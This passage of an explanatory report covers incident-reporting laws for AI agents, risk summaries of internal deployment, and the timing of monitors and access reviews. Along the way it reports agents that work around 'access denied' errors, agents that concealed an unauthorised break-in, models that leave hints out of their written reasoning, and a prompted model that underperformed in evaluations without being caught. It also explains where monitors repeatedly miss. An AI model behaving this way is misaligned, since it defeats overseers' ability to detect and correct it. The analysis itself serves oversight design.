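None of these documents sets a deadline or a penalty, and developers can enforce them only through training. The company that runs an agent can make compliance easier by giving the agent a tool to report its own and other agents' mistakes. Without such a tool, the maintenance agent could mention the deletion only in its transcript, which people might never read.

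### How often models disclose their own violations

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. Some hints came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used such a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 41% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the researchers did not ask either one whether it had broken a rule.

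Asking a model whether it broke its instructions helps reveal violations. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this report only for honesty, so admitting a violation did not lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

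That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The model would have left about 9% of its violations unreported if it had misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them. The rate of disclosure also depends heavily on training. In Google's experiment with pressure on written reasoning, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them more than tripled.

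An agent also cannot report a mistake it has not noticed. The maintenance agent believed that the fathers and sons were duplicates, so it would have honestly reported that the session went well. Self-reports are easy enough to collect after every session, and an admission is worth investigating, but a report without one is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### The organisation that runs the agent

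Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems.

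High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing people's credit and running safety components of critical infrastructure. Merging customer records is not on the list, so the company would probably not have to report under the AI Act even if its agent destroyed the whole customer table.

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers that case better. It counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, whether a person or an agent typed the command. A company subject to the regulation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The deletion of 40,000 customer records could therefore require a report, though perhaps not if the company restored them from a backup within minutes.

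American state laws on frontier AI do not require reports from companies that merely use a model. Those companies may still have to report under data breach laws or their contracts.

### The developer of the model

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Illinois was the third state to adopt it. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition of that term is nearly identical in AGORA's archived copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial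 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

An incident qualifies in one of four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

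A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

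In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers reporting for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the Code of Practice gives them one way to meet those duties. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code applies only to developers that have signed it, although the others must still show that they comply with the Act.

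| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Recurring summary of internal-use risk | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | None | Set by member states | December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None, but model reports must describe internal use | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
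| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

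If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, an amendment cut New York's maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. It also delayed enforcement to January 2027, so as of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state reporting duties in effect.

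The fines apply only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so. For any large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue.

### The summary of risk from internal use

Developers use their strongest models internally before outsiders can use them. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff were using by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During such a period, no customers or independent researchers can notice a problem. The three state laws therefore require large developers to send the state a regular summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

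SB 53 barely specifies what this summary must contain. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has assessed little will have little to send, although its published safety framework must explain how it assesses such risks. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that California receives no underlying evaluation data and has no independent way to verify what it is told. The public cannot check the summaries either, because they are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

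Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller standard for a useful report, in which the developer argues that internal use of the model is acceptably safe and sets out the evidence. The report covers two threats separately: a model that acts harmfully on its own initiative, and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity.

For a model, means covers its skill at hacking and its ability to reason without leaving a readable trace. Evidence on motive includes tests in which the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and any misconduct seen in real use. Opportunity covers the model's permissions, how much of its code reaches production without human review, and how well the monitors work. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments based on a lack of means will weaken as models improve, so a report that relies on them will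 soon be out of date.

If a developer used an agent like the maintenance agent on its own systems, a useful summary for the state might report that monitors read 97% of sessions, caught 41 of 50 planted violations and raised 300 false alarms, and explain why the other 3% of sessions went unread. Stating only that the developer monitors its agents would tell the state almost nothing. The summary would also give the strongest argument against the developer's conclusion and explain any missing evidence, as the proposed standard requires. Without that explanation, an official could not tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

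Quarterly reports can miss the period when a model is used internally before its announcement. If that period lasts 42 days and the reporting dates are unrelated to the launch, there is only a 46% chance that a report falls within it. Delaney and colleagues would keep the quarterly report as a backstop, but also require an update within 14 days whenever a riskier model or a serious incident undermines the previous safety argument. A minor change, such as one new tool, could wait for the next quarterly report.

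Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add some measures that outsiders could track over time, such as how long agents usually run without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Disclosure may reveal trade secrets to competitors, or weaknesses in the safeguards to attackers and even to misaligned models, so they propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors. Delaney and colleagues likewise want the section on human insiders to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a description of the defences to get around them.

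These proposals for good practice go further than the law does. Their value depends on whether the state employs people who can understand the reports and ask difficult questions about them.

### Internal incidents outside the laws

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) noted that experts had already identified internal use as a potential loophole in rules for frontier AI. The newer state laws mention internal use, but their definition of an incident excludes many events that a security team would consider serious.

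| Internal incident | Why SB 53 may not require a report |
|---|---|
| An agent at an ordinary company deletes the customer table | The company did not develop the model |
| A developer's agent openly bypasses a restriction to finish a task | It deceived nobody, and nobody was hurt |
| An intruder steals a model's weights, but nobody is injured | Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury |
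| A model deceives its monitors during a test meant to provoke deception | The law exempts such tests |
| An agent built on a smaller model sabotages the developer's research | The model is below the computing threshold |

The second row probably covers most of what monitors find. The agent at OpenAI that tried several ways around an "access denied" error would belong there. The break-in at Hugging Face might too, since nobody died and any duty to report would depend on whether the agents' concealment counted as deception that materially raised catastrophic risk.

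The EU Code of Practice is usefully broader because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable within five days even if nobody is injured. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Kwon and Casper note that California and New York require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word. They add that California has no register of the developers its law covers. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements, which identify the companies but not the models they use internally.

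### Deadlines that run from discovery

Each of these deadlines starts when the developer learns something. A company that does not look for incidents may never start the clock.

California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, which could mean when a monitor flags it or when a lawyer agrees that it meets the definition. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer there cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion.

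Shortening the reporting deadline speeds up reports only slightly when detection is slow. For the intruder whom a cumulative-sum detector found after 69 days, a 15-day deadline would mean a report up to 84 days after the misuse began, and a 72-hour deadline up to 72 days. Halving the detection delay and keeping the 15-day deadline would cut the total to about 50 days. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had submitted to a police website, and most deadlines of this kind would have started only near the end of that time.

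A reporting duty can even make a company less willing to look. Suppose monitoring costs M a year and finds an incident with probability q. Catching the incident early saves the company B, but reporting it costs R in investigations, bad publicity and lost business. If only money matters, the company monitors when

q(B − R) > M.

Suppose q is 20%, B is $5 million and M is $600,000. With no duty to report, R is zero and monitoring is worth $1 million a year, which is more than M, so the company monitors. If reporting an incident would cost $3 million, monitoring is worth only $400,000 a year, which is less than M, so the company stops.

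Real developers have other reasons to monitor. An agent that escapes its limits may steal the company's own secrets, which makes B large, and many staff care about safety for its own sake. The incentive to monitor is weakest when outsiders would bear most of the harm, because B includes only the company's own losses. Public reporting matters most for those same incidents.

### Duties to monitor, whistleblowers and audits

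The most direct remedy is to require monitoring and penalise companies that don't do it. In the example, a 50% chance of a $1 million fine for inadequate monitoring would add $500,000 to the expected value of monitoring, enough to make it worthwhile again. The rule has to define adequate monitoring, for instance by setting a minimum coverage and requiring regular tests with planted violations. Otherwise, companies could comply with a monitor that almost never flags anything.

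SB 53 indirectly imposes a version of this duty. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. A developer that promised to monitor all its agents and left some out would therefore be in violation even if it found no incident. But each company writes its own framework, so companies also have a reason to make vague promises. New York asks developers to describe their approach "in detail", which may help a little.

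Employees can report problems that their company has chosen not to look for. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish covered employees who disclose a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors at least once a quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

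The main limitation is that only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility in this way. A contractor would probably not qualify, nor would a billing engineer who happened to see agents exchanging unauthorised messages. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but it may be less useful where the danger is real and no law forbids it.

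Illinois copies California's definition and internal channel but not its rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general protections.

All three states must also set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so researchers have somewhere to send evidence if a developer ignores them. Officials must review the reports they get from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

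Audits are another check, and Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly independent audit as the main difference from the other two laws. From 2028, auditors will have access to all the materials they reasonably need, and developers may not tie the auditors' pay to the result. The audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks, transparency and internal-use summaries, but incident reporting is in another part. An auditor will therefore check whether the developer followed its own process for identifying incidents, but need not check whether it reported every incident it found.

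A yearly visit can also miss what happens between visits. Charnock and colleagues prefer assessors who work continuously inside the company, publish detailed findings at least quarterly, and take serious unresolved concerns to the board or, eventually, to a government body. Assessors who have direct access to the monitoring logs can check them even if the company chooses not to.

California may move in this direction. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting. The state published its recommendations on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers. They are proposals for legislation,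 so SB 53 is unchanged for now.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No federal statute had overridden the state laws by the end of November 2026.

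### The risk of too many reports

Broader definitions and heavier penalties would bring in more reports, and some of them would be worthless. Banks, which must report transactions that might involve money laundering, have long had this problem. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argues that very high fines for missed reports lead banks to report so much that investigators cannot tell which transactions the banks really find suspicious.

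The same could happen with agents. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents found about 1,000 moderate cases in five months, many of them tests by its own staff. If the company had to send them all to the state and an official spent two hours on each, reviewing them would occupy two or three officials full time, for one type of agent at one developer. A serious case would wait in the same queue as the staff tests. The state would also build up a detailed record of the company's weaknesses, which would interest the same attackers as the company's own transcripts.

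This is a good reason not to send every flag to the government within 72 hours, but a weak reason not to collect the information at all. Urgent reports can keep a high threshold while the quarterly summary uses a low one. Delaney and colleagues recommend a low threshold for the misbehaviour that developers list in their periodic reports, because those reports are meant to reveal early warning signs. A developer could give the number of cases of each type, describe the worst few in detail and say how many hours each went unnoticed. An official could read that in an afternoon and would see if agents had begun to bypass restrictions twice as often as in the previous quarter.

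Urgent reports require little paperwork. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The developer can amend the form later, so a company that is unsure can file early and correct the details once it knows more. It has less reason to do so if officials treat every early report as an admission of fault, so the states will have to respond more harshly to late reports than to mistaken ones.

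## Periodic review and how its detection delay compares

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery has no effect until someone discovers the misuse. Reviewers may discover it during an access review, also called access recertification, in which they check at set intervals whether each account still needs its permissions. For example, the *Access Review Procedure* at GitLab, a software company, assigns a compliance team to run the review and follow up on its findings, while the owner of each system confirms who should have access.

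### A quarterly review of the maintenance agent

Suppose the company reviews the maintenance agent on 1 October. The agent now receives credentials one task at a time, so the reviewer lists everything the policy engine would let the agent request, plus any older credentials that still work. The list has to come from the policy engine, the issuing service and the database, because a list from the agent's own team would omit any access the team had forgotten.

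The reviewer asks the agent's owner, who heads the database team, to justify each permission, and compares the answers with 90 days of logs.

| Permission | Owner's justification | Use in the past 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge customer records | The agent's main job | 17,000 sessions | Keep |
| Archive old orders | A backlog, now cleared | 1,000 sessions, all in one week of August | Remove |
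| Read support comments | A trial in the spring | None | Remove |
| Log in directly with the old password | None; the owner thought it no longer worked | Two logins from an unknown address | Disable at once and investigate |

The reviewer needs both the owner's answers and the logs. A reviewer who looked only at usage would have let the agent keep its permission to archive orders, and the owner could not have mentioned two logins that nobody on the team knew about.

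Permissions don't show whether the agent used them well, so the reviewer also reads some of the quarter's 18,000 sessions. If one session a day involves misuse, a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 139 sessions, or 23 hours of reading at ten minutes each. If there was only one bad session in the quarter, a sample of 139 would have less than a 1% chance of including it.

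Finally, an engineer removes the unjustified permissions. The reviewer should then make a test request for each one and confirm that the system refuses it, since someone can close a ticket without the permission having been removed.

### How often the rules require a review

Companies that handle payment cards follow a security standard called PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025) requires them to review employee and supplier accounts at least every six months. For application and system accounts, each company sets the interval through its own risk analysis. In both cases, managers must acknowledge that the access remains appropriate. An agent with its own service account could therefore go longer between reviews than the employee who supervises it, although it may do far more in that time.

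The NIST catalogue of security controls does not set a review interval for any kind of account. Its control AC-2 requires organisations to review accounts at a frequency they define and to monitor how people and programs use them. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces this control on its current page, *Access Control (AC)*, without setting a frequency. Its earlier requirement for the most sensitive services, according to Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*, was monthly review for privileged access and review every six months for other access.

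FedRAMP's newer *Identity and Access Management* (2026) instead requires providers to use just-in-time, least-privilege access and to review it "persistently", for programs as well as people. *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, from the programme's pilot phase, gives an idea of what that can mean in practice. Providers were to validate machine-based resources at least every three or seven days, and other resources every three months.

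"Continuous" is also a flexible term. The standard American guide to continuous monitoring is NIST's Special Publication 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011). *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (2011), the NIST bulletin that introduces the guide, explains that "continuous" means assessing controls and risks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions". Continuous checks can therefore have pauses between them. A quarterly check might qualify for an agent that reads a public product catalogue, while an hourly one might be too slow for an agent that can delete a customer table in a minute. The useful figure is how long misuse would last before someone found it, whatever an organisation calls its programme.

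### Reviewers who approve everything

A periodic review helps only if the reviewer is willing to revoke permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* reports that reviewers revoke very few, and attributes this to reviews that are hard to use. A reviewer may face hundreds of lines of technical permission names. Approving a permission takes one click and breaks nothing, whereas revoking it might stop a colleague's work.

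The researchers interviewed ten experts and then tested the effect of changing the default choice in an experiment with 102 people. Participants' decisions to revoke changed significantly, and they finished faster and with less stress. This is good evidence that the form's design affects the outcome, but weaker evidence that it improves judgement, because someone who accepts a default of "revoke" may examine the permission no more closely than someone who accepts a default of "approve".

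The company can set a safer default for an agent by letting any permission expire unless the owner renews it with a written reason. This can cause rare jobs to fail, such as a year-end archive that can't run in December because nobody renewed its permission in October. The company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding a few harmless but unnecessary permissions before each review and counting how many the reviewers remove.

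### The average delay

Suppose misuse starts at a random moment and continues, and the company holds a review every T days. Each review finds ongoing misuse with probability q, regardless of what earlier reviews missed.

The first review comes T/2 days after the misuse starts, on average. Every review that misses it adds another T days, and the average number of misses before the first success is 1/q − 1. The expected delay is therefore

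T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2).

If reviews take place every 90 days and each finds half of the misuse present, the average detection delay is 90 × 1.5, or 135 days. One case in 16 goes undetected through its first four reviews.

| Interval between reviews | Finds 20% of misuse | Finds 50% | Finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 135 days | 45 days | 18 days |
| 90 days | 405 days | 135 days | 55 days |
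| 180 days | 810 days | 270 days | 110 days |

A monthly review that finds one case in five detects cases no sooner, on average, than a quarterly review that finds half. A company that triples the number of reviews without adding staff may gain nothing, because hurried reviewers miss more.

Now suppose a monitor examines the agent's activity every day, and the misuse also occurs every day. If the monitor catches it on any given day with independent probability p, detection takes 1/p days on average. The monitor is faster than the quarterly review when

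1/p < 135, or p > 0.74%.

A monitor can easily detect misuse sooner than a periodic review. Even a quarterly review that never missed anything would take 45 days on average. If there is one bad session a day, a monitor that caught just over 2.2% of them would be faster, and one with 90% coverage and an 80% catch rate would take about 1.4 days. The cumulative-sum detector, which needed 69 days to find a faint intruder, would also be faster than the review with a 135-day delay.

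However, p has to cover the whole process up to the point where someone responds. If a monitor flags 80% of bad sessions but nobody reads the queue, its p is zero. The misuse must also be frequent. If it happens on about one day in 30, the monitor has to catch roughly one act in five to match the quarterly review, although a reviewer may also find rare misuse harder to spot.

### When the monitor's misses repeat

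The 1/p formula assumes that the monitor's chance of catching misuse each day is independent of whether it missed it before, which is often untrue. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful cases in tests and its misses are random, the chance that it misses the same daily misuse ten times in a row is about one in ten million. But if it misses 20% of cases because it cannot recognise one particular kind of misuse, it will miss that kind every day, however long the misuse continues. Either kind of monitor would get the same score in a test that ran each case once.

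Repeated misses are especially likely when an AI model monitors an AI agent. If the maintenance agent wrongly merges fathers' records with their sons', and the monitor accepts a matching name and address as proof that they belong to one person, the monitor will face the same case again in the next session. Two hundred daily sessions therefore provide little more chance of detection than one.

A reviewer who uses other evidence can break the pattern. Customer complaints might show that sons are receiving their fathers' bills, or the number of customers in the database might have fallen faster than the company expected. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of misuse on the first day and can never catch the rest, and the quarterly review finds half of whatever is under way. With the monitor alone, the average delay has no limit, because a fifth of cases last forever. With the review alone, it is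 135 days. With both, it is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 135 ≈ 28 days.

Reviewers repeat their mistakes too. An owner who accepted a weak reason for a permission in July will probably accept it again in October. If a review misses half of all misuse because the reviewer never looks in the right place, later reviews will miss the same half, so the 135-day average is wrong. Changing the reviewer or the evidence they examine may therefore help more than reviewing more often.

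### When the harm comes first

Delay matters only while there is still harm to prevent. If misuse causes harm a each day up to a maximum H, and detection takes L days, then

total harm = min(aL, H).

The intruder who copies 447 extra records a day takes about 60,000 in 135 days and 31,000 in 69 days, so faster detection roughly halves the loss. But the agent told to delete 40,000 records finishes within seconds, before the monitor reads the transcript 11 minutes later and well before the next quarterly review, so only an access limit or a blocking check can prevent that harm.

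Finding the deletion early still makes recovery easier, because backups and saved originals are kept only for a limited time. The company can restore merged records for 30 days after a merge. A quarterly review has a one-in-three chance of falling within that period, so if it finds half of the mistaken merges, it finds one in six in time to restore the records.

Attackers may also finish between reviews. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens exported data from Salesforce over ten days in August 2025, and a quarterly review would have had about a one-in-nine chance of falling in that period. A review several months earlier could have helped more if reviewers had questioned why a sales chat agent could read support cases. The delay formula leaves out this benefit because it covers only misuse that has already begun.

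### What each method detects best

Monitoring is best at detecting single acts, such as a deletion, a payment or an unusual login, while periodic reviews are better at finding problems that no single act reveals.

Suppose the company lets the maintenance agent read support comments in April and email customers in June, each time for a good reason. Combined with the agent's access to private data, these permissions complete the lethal trifecta that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The monitor has nothing to flag because every session so far has been harmless, but a reviewer who looks at the agent's full list of permissions can see the danger.

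An agent's purpose can also change. If the marketing team starts using the maintenance agent to rank customers by spending, a monitor that compares the agent's actions with its assigned task will detect no mismatch. Catching the change requires a reviewer who asks whether the agent should have that task.

Reviews can also find faults in the monitor itself, which cannot flag sessions it never receives. METR, an outsider, went looking for gaps in Anthropic's monitoring and discovered that it missed sub-agent calls. NIST tells organisations to review their monitoring programmes and check that the measures are still relevant and the data complete. But Charnock and colleagues warn that such findings go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing how they monitor their agents.

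### Fixed, event-triggered and unannounced reviews

Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to time outside assessments of AI developers, and most of their reasoning also applies to a company that reviews its own agents. Fixed dates are easy to plan for, let reviewers compare results over time, and prevent anyone from postponing an awkward review indefinitely. But they also give those under review time to tidy up their documents and behaviour beforehand.

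An event-triggered review follows a change that makes the previous review unreliable. For the maintenance agent, the triggers might be a new model, a new tool, a wider permission, a change of owner, a change to the monitor or a serious incident. This directs effort to where the risk has changed, but someone has to report the event. The company can reduce its reliance on reports by having the issuing service open a review automatically whenever anyone widens the agent's permissions. It still needs reviews at fixed intervals, because many small changes can add up without any one of them triggering a review.

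Unannounced reviews give a better picture of normal conditions than announced ones. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear and food inspectors use them, but that they are expensive at an AI developer, which may have to vet visitors and make staff available at short notice. They also add less when the material being assessed is hard to manipulate. Unannounced reviews are much less expensive when a company conducts them internally. If the logs are stored where the agent's team cannot alter them, a reviewer can sample sessions on any day without telling anyone.

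Unpredictable review dates do lengthen the average delay. If a review has the same small probability of happening each day, and reviews happen every T days on average, the average wait for the next one is T days, regardless of when the last one happened. The expected delay is then T/q, or 180 days in the example, compared with 135 days for fixed dates.

That comparison assumes that misuse starts at times unrelated to the review schedule. An employee who knows the dates can start misusing the agent's account the day after a review, which also raises the average delay under fixed dates to 180 days. An employee who can remove all traces before each review may never be caught. If reviews are unannounced, neither employee can count on a period without one.

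### The theory of inspection timing

Economists have long studied whether to inspect on fixed or random dates. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows that the better choice depends on the purpose of the inspection.

In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random. The firm can make high quality more likely through effort, which costs money and which nobody else can observe. It earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator commits to a plan in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

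The firm does so only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ s, where s = k(r+λ)/λ.

Here τ is the time until the next inspection, and E is the average over its possible values. The firm discounts future income at rate r, λ measures how quickly quality changes, and k is the cost of effort. The left side measures how much today's effort will count at the next inspection. Effort counts less when the inspection is further off, because the firm values distant income less and the quality it gains today may be lost by then. The threshold s is the minimum that effort must count to be worth its cost.

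With fixed dates, the left side is lowest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator must schedule inspections close enough together to motivate the firm even then, which gives the firm more motivation than necessary for the rest of the period. With random inspections at a constant rate, the left side never changes, and the regulator can hold it at s. Fixed inspections require a rate of at least (r+λ)/ln(1/s), whereas random ones require only (r+λ)s/(1−s). If s is 0.5, the fixed schedule takes 44% more inspections to motivate the same effort.

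The result reverses when the regulator mainly wants information and does not need to motivate the firm. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so another inspection would be a waste, but it becomes more valuable over time because the quality may have changed. The best plan is to inspect on a fixed date, once the information is worth the cost. A random inspection may come the day after the last one, or long after the regulator needed it. Varas and colleagues give aircraft checks as an example of fixed inspections and restaurant hygiene checks as an example of random ones.

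When both aims matter, the best plan can combine scheduled and random inspections. The regulator waits a set period after inspecting a firm. It then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant probability of inspection over time. A company with hundreds of agents could likewise wait a month after reviewing each agent, then add it to a pool for random selection.

The model assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth, but an access review does not always do so. The model also relies on reputation to motivate the firm, without fines. Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial incentives would make fixed reviews more attractive, because the firm would then need less motivation from inspections. They cite a field experiment in which injury rates fell 9.4% at companies subject to random workplace-safety inspections, compared with uninspected ones.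 This supports inspecting companies, but it does not show that random dates work better than fixed ones, because the comparison group had no inspections.

Other models broadly agree on incentives, with one exception. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) lets an employer design the monitoring as well as its timing, and finds that rare, informative signals arriving at random motivate a worker best. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspector who also wants people to admit their own violations, and finds that fixed periodic inspections, suspended while someone is reporting a violation, achieve the greatest possible compliance. A company that relies on teams to report their agents' mistakes therefore has a reason to keep some reviews on known dates.

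### When inspection affects an agent's behaviour

The incentive argument works only if the party under inspection can respond to the chance of getting caught. Employees usually can, but an AI agent responds only if it has some information about the inspections, can change its behavior in response, and has a goal that the results affect.

An inspection schedule does not deter errors. The maintenance agent merges fathers' records with their sons' because it believes they are duplicates, and it would do so under any schedule. In a takeover, the attacker may respond to the schedule, but the agent is only following the attacker's text. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task may not respond either, if its instructions and training give it no reason to care about a review next month. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face continued even after writing that the attack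 was probably unauthorised.

Training can make a model's behavior depend on inspections even if the model never thinks about them. Suppose a shortcut earns a model one point in training, and an inspection that catches it takes away ten. If inspections catch fewer than one shortcut in ten, the model gains points on average by taking shortcuts, and training will tend to reinforce them. Catching more shortcuts should discourage them, but may also teach the model to hide what it does. Inspecting an agent after deployment has no such effect unless the developer uses the results in training or the agent learns about them in some other way.

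A model with a settled goal of its own would be different, because it might behave well whenever it expected a review. There is some evidence that models have the skill to do this. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, even by monitors designed to catch this. Because Astra was prompted, the result shows that it has the ability but is little evidence of how often it would do this unasked. Reviewers still have good reason to sample ordinary work, since an agent may be able to recognise a special test.

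The company should therefore review most of today's agents soon after a change of model, task or permission, when a review is likely to reveal the most, and otherwise on a fixed schedule. Random reviews are more useful for checking on the people around the agent. The owner who approves its permissions, the engineer who exempts a job from monitoring and the employee who borrows its account all know about the reviews and can behave differently when one is due.

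## What the record of human insiders shows

The US government has replaced periodic reviews of its security clearance holders with continuous checks. The change covers several million people and began before most companies had AI agents, so there are some years of results to examine.

### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Investigators used to recheck each clearance holder's finances, conduct and foreign contacts at long intervals. Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* gives these as ten years for a Secret clearance and five for Top Secret. The government sometimes extended these intervals. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 document that allowed six years for Top Secret because of a backlog. Someone who ran up serious debts soon after one investigation could keep their access for years before the next.

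By April 2018, about 725,000 background investigations were waiting, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2021) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. That year the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that replaces scheduled reinvestigations with continuous vetting. OPM, the federal personnel office, argues in its guidance *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* that agencies can now manage risks in near real time instead of once every five years.

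DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most federal background investigations, monitors enrolled people. Automated checks search for records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and eligibility for access. They run daily or monthly, depending on the database. When a new record produces an alert, staff check that it is genuine and worth pursuing, and investigators then gather the facts. Adjudicators, who decide on clearances, then suspend or revoke the person's access or let them keep it, sometimes after helping them deal with the problem.

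Vergun describes a case that went through these steps quickly. On 31 July, DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, issued over an incident the day before. Staff validated the alert and told the person's security manager and the police. The police arrested the person, who lost access. The next reinvestigation was five and a half years away, and a DCSA official said the agency might not have learned of the warrant until then. However, the employer could well have heard about an arrest for attempted murder sooner by another route.

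By October 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared service members, civilians and contractors, about 3.6 million people, in the programme. Its first version required only three of the seven kinds of check: eligibility, terrorism and crime. An enrolled person could therefore go bankrupt without triggering an alert. The full version also requires agencies to use their own information, including records of what people do on government computers where appropriate. In 2021, GAO found that only five agencies met that standard.

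### The end of scheduled reinvestigations

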